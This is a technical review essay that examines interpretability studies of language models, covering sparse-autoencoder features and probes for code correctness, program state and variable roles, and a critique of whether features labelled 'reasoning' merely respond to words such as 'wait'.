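In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, published in October 2025, Kriz Tahimic and Charibeth Cheng looked for SAE features that separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They gave Gemma-2-2B about 1,000 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each prompt contained a problem description, three tests and the line "# Solution:". A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did.

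Tahimic and Cheng recorded the features at the last token of each prompt. They used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for their results. After discarding features that were active on more than 2% of general text, they searched all 26 layers for the feature with the largest t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{inc}} - \mu_{\text{cor}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{inc}}^2/n_{\text{inc}} + \sigma_{\text{cor}}^2/n_{\text{cor}}}}$$

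Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero activations, and $n$ is the number of programs. The subscripts show whether the model's program for a problem was incorrect or correct. Reversing the subtraction gave them a second feature, for predicting correct programs.

They measured both features by F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of the relevant programs it finds). The last row of the table shows the F1 of a predictor that gives the same answer for every program.

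| | Predicting incorrect programs | Predicting correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.703 | 0.362 |
| Recall | 0.985 | 0.828 |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.504 |
| F1 of always giving that answer | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as an anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code. They suggest using the incorrect-code feature to flag programs for developers to review.

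However, the asymmetry is mostly due to the unequal numbers of correct and incorrect programs. About 70% of the programs were incorrect, so a predictor that always answers "incorrect" does as well as the feature for incorrect programs. The published percentages fit a test set of 272 incorrect and 116 correct programs. If those were the counts, the feature flagged 381 of the 388 programs as incorrect, including 113 of the 116 correct ones. The feature for correct programs was more informative, since it at least beat a predictor that always answers "correct".

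AUROC, which doesn't depend on the size of the groups, was about 0.6 for both features. With a test set of this size, that is probably better than chance, but the signal is weak and shows no asymmetry.

The same problem affects a test of robustness. As Tahimic and Cheng raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, the alarm's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. But programs generated at higher temperatures fail more often, and a predictor that always answers "incorrect" would also reach 0.986 if 97% of the programs failed.

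The researchers measured the features before the model had written any code, so even an accurate predictor wouldn't have shown that the model can tell whether a program is correct. The features could instead reflect how hard the problem looked. A better test would compare the features after each of several programs for the same prompt, some correct and some not.

### Steering towards correct programs

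For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose features by how much more often they were active on correct programs than on incorrect ones, or the reverse. Adding the direction for correct programs fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones, which works out to 11 fixed and 17 broken. In one case, steering changed a function that returned zero for every character into one that counted characters correctly. Steering also increased attention to the tests in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, which may explain some of the corrections.

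Steering towards incorrect programs was less successful. It needed about ten times the strength, and the model ended up repeating the digit 8. The tokens this feature makes most likely are mainly variants of "eight".

Tahimic and Cheng also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write the correct direction to the residual stream. This ruined 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature, and they conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. But the model then wrote comments or nothing, rather than faulty programs. The prompt ends with a comment, and the direction makes spaces, tabs and comment marks more likely, so it may only help the model get from the comment to properly formatted code. Removing it would then ruin correct programs even if it had nothing to do with correctness. The control was also a single feature from layer 1, while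 the direction came from layer 16.

### Reading a program's state

Researchers can also look for meaning by checking whether the model tracks a program's state, such as the current values of its variables. Jin and Rinard (2023) did this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, using Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. Their programs had no loops or conditions and used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

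They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, with each pair showing where the robot started and what the grid looked like at the end. The training text never included the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

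Jin and Rinard then recorded the model's activations, averaged over its layers, as it wrote each command. They also ran the unfinished program to find the robot's state at that point. They trained probes on these pairs to predict the robot's position relative to its starting point, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. For example, if the robot starts facing north and the model has written "turn right, move", the probes should predict that the robot is facing east and, unless an obstacle blocked the move, is one square east of its starting point.

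A linear probe reached 63.2%, averaged over the three properties. MLP probes, which have more capacity, reached 79.1% with one layer and 82.3% with two. In the second half of training, the probes improved along with the model's programs, and a straight-line fit between the two had an R² of 0.82 to 0.90.

Probe accuracy can be misleading when the programs are too similar. About a fifth of the way through training, the model responded to every prompt by picking up a marker nine times. This left the probes little to learn, so their accuracy at that point is weak evidence about the model.

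### Does the model or the probe interpret the program?

The activations might contain only the starting grid and the commands so far, and a probe trained on the correct states could then learn to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. They kept the same programs and activations, ran the programs under the new rules, and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. The new probes should do about as well as the original ones if the activations held only the commands, and worse if the activations held the robot's states under the original rules.

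In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, every command gets a different meaning, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. After "turn right, move", a robot that started facing north would be one square west and facing west in the swapped version. In the other version, it would be one square north and facing west.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
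|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the program's state. However, swapping left and right lowered the two-layer probe's accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, so that probe could be doing much of the interpreting. Jin and Rinard point out that the swapped path is often a mirror image of the original. A probe could therefore work out the swapped state from the original state, so the drop could be small whether the model represents the state or the probe does much of the interpreting.

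Changing all the commands produces larger drops, but it also makes the task harder. In the original language, the two marker commands don't affect the robot's position or direction, so a probe can ignore them. Under the new rules, all five commands move or turn the robot. A probe working from a bare list of commands would have to track more of them, and its accuracy could fall for that reason alone. Shuffling the original meanings so that every command gets a new one would avoid this problem.

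The best evidence for Jin and Rinard's conclusion is that the gap between the probe's accuracy on the original meanings and on the swapped ones widened in the second half of training, as the model wrote more correct programs. If the probe were doing all the interpreting, there would be no obvious reason for that gap to grow.

The result is evidence that a small model trained on a very simple language represents program state. It doesn't show that the model uses this representation, because Jin and Rinard changed the probes' prediction targets rather than the model's activations.

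*Thinking Machines* (2025) gives a more sceptical account of larger models, attributing their apparent tracking of program state to statistical patterns in their training code. It predicts that this tracking will break down when code departs from familiar templates. Jin and Rinard's model also learned from text, but that text never included the intermediate states the model seems to represent. Researchers can rewrite ordinary code to investigate whether the same is true of a general language model.

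### Code with changed names and changed behaviour

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, rewrote programs without changing what they do. They renamed variables, reversed the two sides of comparisons, turned "for" loops into "while" loops, and swapped the branches of "if" statements while negating the condition. Like Shen and colleagues in their work on misleading names, they tested the models' answers, not their features.

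At least two studies from 2026 use such rewrites to test what is inside a model. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested both SAE features and probes. They classified variables by their role in a program, using a scheme from research on how people understand code. The scheme has eleven roles, and a variable's role depends on how its value changes, regardless of its name. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates values, such as a running total. A "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, such as 1, 2, 3. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far, such as the lowest price.

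Vasson and colleagues compared 4,238 pairs of variables in C, C++, JavaScript and Python. In each pair, one variable had a given role and the other was similar in kind but lacked it. They also made 1,698 edits that removed a variable's role, and language models reviewed these edits. They then checked whether each method scored the original code higher than the edited code. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges in the table cover five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

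| Method | AUROC on matched pairs | Original scored above edited code |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.906–0.913 | 81.3–87.7% |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 73.9–78.4% |
| Probe on 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 72.2–75.3% |
| One SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62.2–71.3% |

A simple classifier that used only short character sequences in the preceding code scored 75.0% on the edits. The probes on the activations did better, so the activations contain some information about roles that this classifier couldn't get from the text. But the single features did worse than the classifier in all five models, and sets of 64 features did only about as well. Much of the extra information was already missing from the SAEs' reconstructions.

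In Gemma 3 4B, one of the features for most-wanted holders (variables that keep the best value so far) is active on code that updates a minimum, but also on a call to a built-in maximum function and on prose about finding the lowest fares. It seems to represent extremes in general. That is fairly abstract, but the feature alone doesn't distinguish a most-wanted holder from other uses of a maximum or minimum.

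Renaming the variable lowered the AUROC of the probes on the activations by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, while the AUROC of a classifier that used only the name fell from 0.602 to chance. The probes therefore don't depend much on the variable's own name, but they could still have used the other names and the comments, which Vasson and colleagues left unchanged.

The probes were also less sensitive to behaviour than their rankings suggest. They usually gave a variable a lower score after an edit removed its role, but 68% to 71% of the edited variables stayed above the threshold for having the role, so an alarm based on these probes would miss most of the changes. Some errors may come from the training labels, which a program assigned. When people checked 660 variables, the program's labels had a precision of 0.855 and a recall of 0.678.

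Vasson and colleagues also tried to change the roles in code that the models wrote. Removing a feature's direction from Gemma 3 12B eliminated the intended role in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Removing the feature's direction changed the role and left a program that passed its tests not clearly more often than removing random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for most-wanted holders eliminated the role every time, but so did removing at least one random feature from the same layer. Tahimic and Cheng's comparison with a single feature from layer 1 can't rule out this kind of general disruption.

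### Programs with one small fault

In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) used a program to make single small changes to correct code. Some changes altered one character, such as a + b to a - b or 5 to 6, and others deleted a whole statement. They kept only the changes that made the code fail its tests.

They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks: HumanEval, which has short self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, whose problems require external software libraries. They computed a direction for correctness by subtracting the average activations for broken programs from the average for correct ones. A program's score is how far its activations point along this direction. They also had another model rewrite the broken programs in a different form, and kept the rewrites that failed in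 the same way.

| Task | Chance | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the correct program above its broken copy | 50% | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| The same, with rewritten broken copies included | 50% | 81.7% | 71.1% |
| Pick the correct program from four separate attempts | 25% | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, with a direction based on real failed attempts | 25% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The direction usually distinguished a program from its broken copy, and rewriting the copy barely affected this. But Ribeiro and colleagues rewrote only the broken programs, so they did not test whether a working program keeps its high score when its form changes.

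On BigCodeBench, the same direction did worse than chance at choosing among separate attempts, partly because the layer that worked best for broken copies wasn't the best for real attempts. Using real attempts to choose the layer raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging whether an independent program is correct.

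One possible explanation is that the direction responds to code that looks odd. A familiar solution with a missing line or a strange return value might stand out even if the model doesn't represent what the program does. A language model's incorrect solution often reads naturally, so it would stand out less. The same explanation could also apply to the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the function with "rihgt" is a damaged copy of a familiar program.

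Probes have also worked on larger pieces of software. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied two models acting as coding agents, which edit existing software and run its tests over dozens of steps. Using 22,714 runs, the researchers trained linear probes to detect whether the current version of the software passed its tests. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.83. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probes fell to 0.50, which is chance, so they hadn't succeeded by memorizing arbitrary labels.

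Shuffling doesn't rule out simpler cues. An agent's context includes the output of the tests it has already run, so a probe might be picking up a recent report of success or failure. Looking only at the steps between an edit and the next test run would help distinguish this from tracking what the code does. Silva and colleagues also found that probes could predict the results of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Since the new code doesn't exist yet, the probes may partly be picking up how likely the agent is to succeed at the task.

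## Can a few words activate a feature labelled "reasoning"?

A few words can often activate such a feature. Ma and colleagues took features that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, and inserting a few words into ordinary text raised the activity of most of them. They then had a language model search for counterexamples to a sample of the remaining features, and none passed. The first result is good evidence that activity on reasoning text doesn't justify the label "reasoning". The second is weaker, because they didn't show that a genuine reasoning feature would pass the same test.

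Jin and Rinard could run a program to find out where the robot was, but no similar procedure shows whether a passage contains reasoning. Researchers therefore start from text that almost certainly contains it, such as a chain of thought (the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer). This text also has distinctive vocabulary, such as "wait", "so" and "first, I need to". A feature that responds to these words and one that responds to reasoning would both be more active on a chain of thought than on a news article.

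### Features chosen by their vocabulary

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that the company DeepSeek had trained to reason like its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They hypothesized that words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" mark moments of reasoning inside the model. To choose the words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems. They found the words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often, removed those common in books, and picked ten by hand.

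They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 and gave each feature a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = r_i H_i^{0.7} - o_i$$

Here $r_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activity near the ten words (from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it), and $o_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ is the normalized entropy of the feature's activity across the ten words, which lowers the score of features that are active near only a few of them. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.5% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If its activity is spread evenly over all ten words, $H_i$ is 1 and the score is 0.004. If it is active only near "wait", $H_i$ is 0 and the score is −0.001.

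Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46, which they interpreted as representing uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They couldn't confidently classify the others.

They also steered the 46 features, adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, nine features improved accuracy by at least 0.5 percentage points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They tested the best nine, and one feature that shortened the model's responses, on two harder benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%. Six of the seven features in their published table improved accuracy on all three benchmarks.

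These gains are suggestive but not conclusive. The largest is just four more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and it is the best result from several features. The nine features had already done well on MATH-500, so their gains on that benchmark are partly a result of selection. The comparison was with no steering, so a random direction might have helped too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the largest gain, because the feature that produced it slightly shortened the model's reasoning on all three benchmarks.

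Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the features depend on reasoning training by looking for matching directions in SAEs trained on different combinations of model and text. None of the 46 appeared with the original Llama model and ordinary text, and 4% appeared when they added reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared, depending on the order of training. This is evidence that the features are connected to what the model learned from reasoning training. But that training also teaches a model to write "wait" and "alternatively" more often, so features for those words could show the same pattern.

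Other researchers have used similar approaches. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks those features by how well they control the model. It reports that changing the model's strategy this way can correct wrong answers, raising accuracy by 7 percentage points. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared Pythia models solving arithmetic word problems with and without a chain of thought, and transferred features from one condition to the other.

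### What would count as a reasoning feature?

Ma and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, across many subjects, and much less active on other text.
- It is not active on text that merely contains phrases associated with reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
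- It stays about as active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style without changing its logic.

The definition is intentionally strict, and its first criterion excludes features for particular kinds of reasoning. For example, a feature that is active when a model detects a contradiction would be inactive on most straightforward calculations, so it would fail the first criterion even if the model used it to correct mistakes. Galichin and colleagues make narrower claims about uncertainty, exploration and reflection, so one of their features could fit its label and still not meet this definition.

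To find candidates, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 samples of reasoning text with 1,000 samples of ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English writing. They used two sources of reasoning text. One, called s1K, has chains of thought for difficult mathematics problems, and the other, General Inquiry, covers a wide range of subjects. Each sample was at most 64 tokens long, and the researchers recorded a feature's highest activation on any token in it. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values:

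$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average of the recorded activations for one kind of text, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation for both kinds. If the averages are 30 and 14 and the standard deviation is 20, then $d$ is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The researchers took the top 100 features in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and source of reasoning text). In the 14 main configurations, the average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. The features clearly distinguish the two kinds of text, and earlier studies used the same kind of evidence to label features as reasoning features.

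However, this way of choosing candidates favours features that respond to individual words. Because each sample is represented by its highest activation, a feature that is active on one "wait" can score as high as one that is active throughout an argument. The short samples may add to this bias, because if they came from the beginnings of the chains of thought, many would mostly restate the problem and announce a plan.

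The two sources of reasoning text also produced mostly different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one source were in the top 100 for the other. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both, so most of these candidates look doubtful under the first criterion even before any words are inserted.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the single tokens, pairs and triples that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 samples of ordinary text and compared the feature's activity with its activity on unaltered ordinary text. They tried eight methods for every feature. Some put three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it or used them to replace random words. Others inserted two pairs or one triple, or kept tokens together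 with the words that usually precede them.

The researchers then calculated $d$ again between the text with insertions and the text without. They classified each feature by its largest effect across the eight methods. The table shows the results for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K and the average over the 14 main configurations.

| Class | Largest effect of inserted words | Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Average of 14 configurations |
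|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 23 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 16 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 55 | 26% |

In the main configurations, the share of features that responded to inserted words ranged from 45%, in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, to 90%, in two layers of the smaller Gemma-3-4B. Across all 22 configurations in the study, which include three more models and two other ways of ranking candidates, the range was 43% to 96%.

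In 8 of the 14 main configurations, the average effect of the inserted words was larger than the average difference between reasoning and ordinary text. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B on s1K, for instance, the average effect was 1.41 and the original difference was 0.89. When a few words raise a feature's activity more than a real chain of thought does, there is little reason to attribute the original difference to reasoning.

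The evidence is weaker for the configuration in the table. Across its 100 features, average activation rose from 417 on ordinary text to 550 with the insertions, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The averages probably depend heavily on a few very active features, and for many others the inserted words account for only part of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text.

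The results also vary between model families. In two Gemma 2 models, only 8% to 20% of the candidates had a medium or large effect, and 44% to 57% were context-dependent. The claim that a few words explain most candidates therefore fits Gemma 3 better than Gemma 2.

### Does using the largest effect inflate the count?

Chance can explain very little here, even though trying eight methods and keeping the largest effect makes a false positive more likely. With 500 samples in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so an effect of 0.2 would be more than three standard errors above zero. If a feature doesn't respond to insertions at all, the probability that any of the eight methods reaches 0.2 is below 1%.

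Keeping the largest effect can still move borderline features into a higher class. If a feature had a true effect of 0.12 with every method, the largest of eight measurements could easily be just above 0.2. This would add some features to the weak class, but it can't explain effects of 0.8 or more.

The weak class is also questionable because a genuine reasoning feature could show an effect of 0.2 when "therefore" is inserted, since the word is some evidence that reasoning is present. If activations were normally distributed, an effect of that size would mean that a text with insertions activates the feature more than a random ordinary text about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. Without the weak class, the average share of features that respond to insertions falls from 74% to 56%, and in the Gemma-3-12B example it falls from 45% to 29%.

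The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of these particular words from the effect of inserting any words. Three stray tokens make a text look odd, and some features may respond to that. In the Gemma-3-12B example, putting tokens at the start of the text was the most effective method for about 70% of features. The placement could matter because some features mark a position in the text, as Lin and colleagues found with jailbreak defences. Inserting three random words in the same places would show how much of the effect depends on using words associated with the feature.

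### Searching for counterexamples

Context-dependent features might represent reasoning, or they might respond to patterns that are too complex for three inserted words to reproduce. Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for such patterns. In each configuration, they tested all the context-dependent features, or a random sample of 20 if there were more than 20.

Gemini received the feature's strongest tokens and phrases, along with reasoning samples showing the feature's activation at each token. It proposed a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, then wrote text that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the feature's top examples. These paraphrases were supposed to keep the reasoning but change the wording and style.

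The researchers ran each text through the model that contained the feature. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded 50% of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind. It then reviewed the evidence and classified the feature.

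Gemini classified none of the 248 features in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 features from the three additional models.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on solutions to simple word problems about marbles, cookies and stamps. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature responded to the phrase "First, I need to", and wrote a passage that began with those words but was about wiping crumbs off a table. The passage activated the feature as strongly as the word problems did. When Gemini rewrote the marble problem without the phrase, still adding 7 and 2 to get 9, the feature was nearly or completely inactive.

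Using paraphrases improves on the first version of the study, from January 2026, in which Gemini wrote new reasoning text that avoided the suspected pattern. A feature for division problems could reasonably be inactive on a new passage about geometry, but it should usually be active on a paraphrase of the text that activates it most strongly.

### Could a genuine feature survive the search?

Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases for a feature and needed only three that failed to activate it. Suppose a genuine reasoning feature misses 10% of good paraphrases, a rate in line with the sensitivities Tian and colleagues measured for other features. If the misses were independent, 50 attempts would still produce at least three misses about 89% of the time. A long enough search would therefore find false negatives for almost any feature.

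Most of the searches were short, however. Ma and colleagues published the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of them needed no more than two. Gemini writes only ten paraphrases in two rounds, and a feature that misses 10% of paraphrases would produce three or more false negatives in ten only about 7% of the time. Most of the tested features must therefore have missed far more than 10%. Three features ran to the limit of ten rounds, and Gemini rejected those as well.

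The short searches are convincing only if the counterexamples are valid, and some of the published ones are doubtful. One of Gemini's supposedly non-reasoning texts describes a person working out which car tyre needs air by looking up the recommended pressure, and another describes a prisoner planning an escape through a ventilation shaft. Ma and colleagues' original definition of reasoning includes "deliberative planning", so a reasoning feature arguably should be active on both.

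Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem and lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One feature was active on a passage in which the writer plans how to discuss the ethics of AI and decides to begin with training data. Gemini's version replaces the plan with a one-sentence claim that ethical risks are most prominent during data collection. If the feature represents planning, it should be inactive on that sentence.

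Ma and colleagues published counterexamples for the 20 features they tested in one configuration. Many of the counterexamples, including the passage about wiping the table, don't have these problems, so the doubtful cases don't overturn the overall result. But they do make the figure of zero out of 248 less certain. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classifications, and the study doesn't report that any person checked whether the texts contained reasoning.

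The most important omission in Ma and colleagues' report is a positive control, a feature with a trusted label that is run through the same search. The Arabic script feature would be a simple choice. Gemini would look for non-Arabic text that activates it strongly and Arabic text that doesn't. A set of features for more abstract concepts would be a better match for reasoning. If Gemini rejected only 5% of the trusted labels, the fact that zero out of 248 reasoning features passed would be strong evidence against them, but if it rejected 95%, that result would mostly reflect how hard the search is to pass.

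A control for reasoning is harder to find because no SAE feature has a trusted "reasoning" label. Researchers could train a probe on reasoning written in many styles, using ordinary text with the same phrases as negative examples. If the probe passed the search on new text, the model would have a direction that meets the criteria, and the SAE would have failed to isolate it. If no probe could pass, the criteria might be too strict for any single direction in that model.

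### The steering test

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test on the three highest-ranked features in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation, the same strength Galichin and colleagues used. They tested the steered model on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
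|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the drops on GPQA Diamond are large and leave the model below the 25% expected from guessing. Worse reasoning alone would not push the score below that level, so the steering may have stopped the model from giving usable answers. If so, the steering was too strong for the test to reveal much about what the features represent.

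The results don't contradict those of Galichin and colleagues, who used a different model and tested 46 features before choosing the best. Steering is also a poor way to tell reasoning from vocabulary in both studies. Ma and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that a model does much better on competition mathematics when the word "wait" replaces the marker that ends its thinking. A feature that only makes "wait" more likely could therefore improve accuracy, because the model has already learned to continue after that word.

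### What the results leave open

A direct test of Galichin and colleagues' claim would run their 46 features through the insertion test and the counterexample search. Ma and colleagues came close to this by testing features from the same model, layer and SAE. In that SAE, 77% of their candidate features on s1K and 59% on General Inquiry responded to inserted words. But they chose the candidates by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, and they don't report how many of the 46 were among them.

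The 46 features may be especially likely to respond to inserted words, because Galichin and colleagues chose them for being active near ten particular words. If a feature labelled "uncertainty" is active on "perhaps" in "perhaps the answer is negative", it could be responding to the doubt or only to the word. To tell which, researchers should also try a passage that expresses doubt without any of the ten words, and one that uses "perhaps" without doubt, as in "perhaps you would like some tea".

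Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing activity on two kinds of text. They tested 100 candidates per configuration, from SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, so a reasoning feature could exist outside the top 100. A feature could also combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or the model could spread information about reasoning over many features, none of which would pass the test alone. Vasson and colleagues found a similar pattern for the roles of variables in code, where probes on the full activations did much better than any single feature. Ma and colleagues also argue mathematically that sparse training tends to keep a recurring cue and lose the more varied activity that accompanies it.

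One response is to use SAEs that work on chunks of text instead of single tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which cites Ma and colleagues, proposes this. A reasoning step usually takes more than one token, so a chunk is a more natural unit for it. But a chunk that contains a reasoning step will often also contain "first, I need to", so these features would need the same insertion and paraphrase tests.

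## Does the extraction method favour simple features?

SAE training probably favours simple features, so a list of mostly simple features is weak evidence that the model itself represents mostly simple things. Researchers see only the features an SAE learns, and its training loss has no term for meaning. The choice of SAE may also matter a lot, since Cho and colleagues found very different numbers of single-token features in different families of SAEs.

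Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, consider two explanations for shallow features. Language models may have no deeper structure to find, or SAEs may miss structure that is there. They think the second is more likely, because SAE training treats each token separately even though meaning usually carries over from one token to the next.

Researchers can test whether the extraction method favours simple features by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different designs on the same model and text. If the share of abstract features changes a lot, the original share depended partly on the SAE.

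### Why a sparsity penalty keeps cues

Ma and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how the sparsity penalty could favour cues over reasoning. They write the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue that is the same in every passage, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is the cue's strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between passages, such as the phrasing and how the writer divides the argument into steps, and $b$ sets its strength. We take $\mathbf{g}$ to be a random combination of $k-1$ directions at right angles to $\mathbf{v}_1$ and to one another, and its average squared length is 1.

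Ma and colleagues then give the SAE a feature for each of the $k$ directions, so that it could rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly if there were no penalty. With the penalty, it chooses the feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$ that minimize

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} |z_i|$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are the directions. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength has its own separate solution: move it towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and set it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue therefore ends up with a strength of $a - \lambda/2$, however large $k$ is.

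The varied part loses more because many directions share its strength. Its typical size in each direction is $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as $k$ grows, while the threshold stays at $\lambda/2$. The ratio of the threshold to the typical size is

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The theorem states that the share of the varied part's squared length that survives, on average, is at most

$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

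For example, if $\lambda/b$ is 0.5, the threshold is $0.25b$. The last column of the table gives the exact average in this model instead of the bound.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size in each | $u$ | Most that can survive | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25$b$ | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125$b$ | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083$b$ | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If the cue were as strong as the whole varied part ($a = b$), it would keep 75% of its strength, or 56% of its squared length, in all three cases. Someone comparing feature activity on reasoning text and ordinary text would then find mostly the cue, even though the varied part started out equally strong.

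### What the mathematical model leaves out

The theorem's most important simplification is the assumption that reasoning itself has no stable direction. The part that varies between passages averages to zero, so the passages share only the cue. If a language model had a direction that was active whenever it reasoned, that direction would be as stable as the one for "wait", and the sparsity penalty would keep it too. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours stable directions. These will be simple only if words and phrases are the most stable thing about reasoning text, which researchers have to test by experiment.

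The percentages also depend heavily on $\lambda/b$. If the ratio were 0.1 instead of 0.5, about 35% of the varied part would remain across 144 directions, and the bound would exceed 100%, so it would rule nothing out.

A real SAE also has to learn its directions, which are not all at right angles, and its encoder computes the feature strengths in one step instead of searching for the best ones. The SAE could learn a single feature for a common pattern within the varied part. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation and rely on their experiments for evidence about real SAEs.

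For TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln\big(2(k-1)\big) + 2\right)$$

With $K = 128$, a common choice, this is below 100% only if the varied part has more than about 2,400 directions. With fewer directions, the theorem gives no reason to expect such an SAE to lose anything.

### Absorption and splitting

Sparsity can also distort a general feature when the SAE has a more specific one, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a feature for the word "short" activates in place of a feature for words starting with "s". Absorption is one reason wider SAEs have lower sensitivity.

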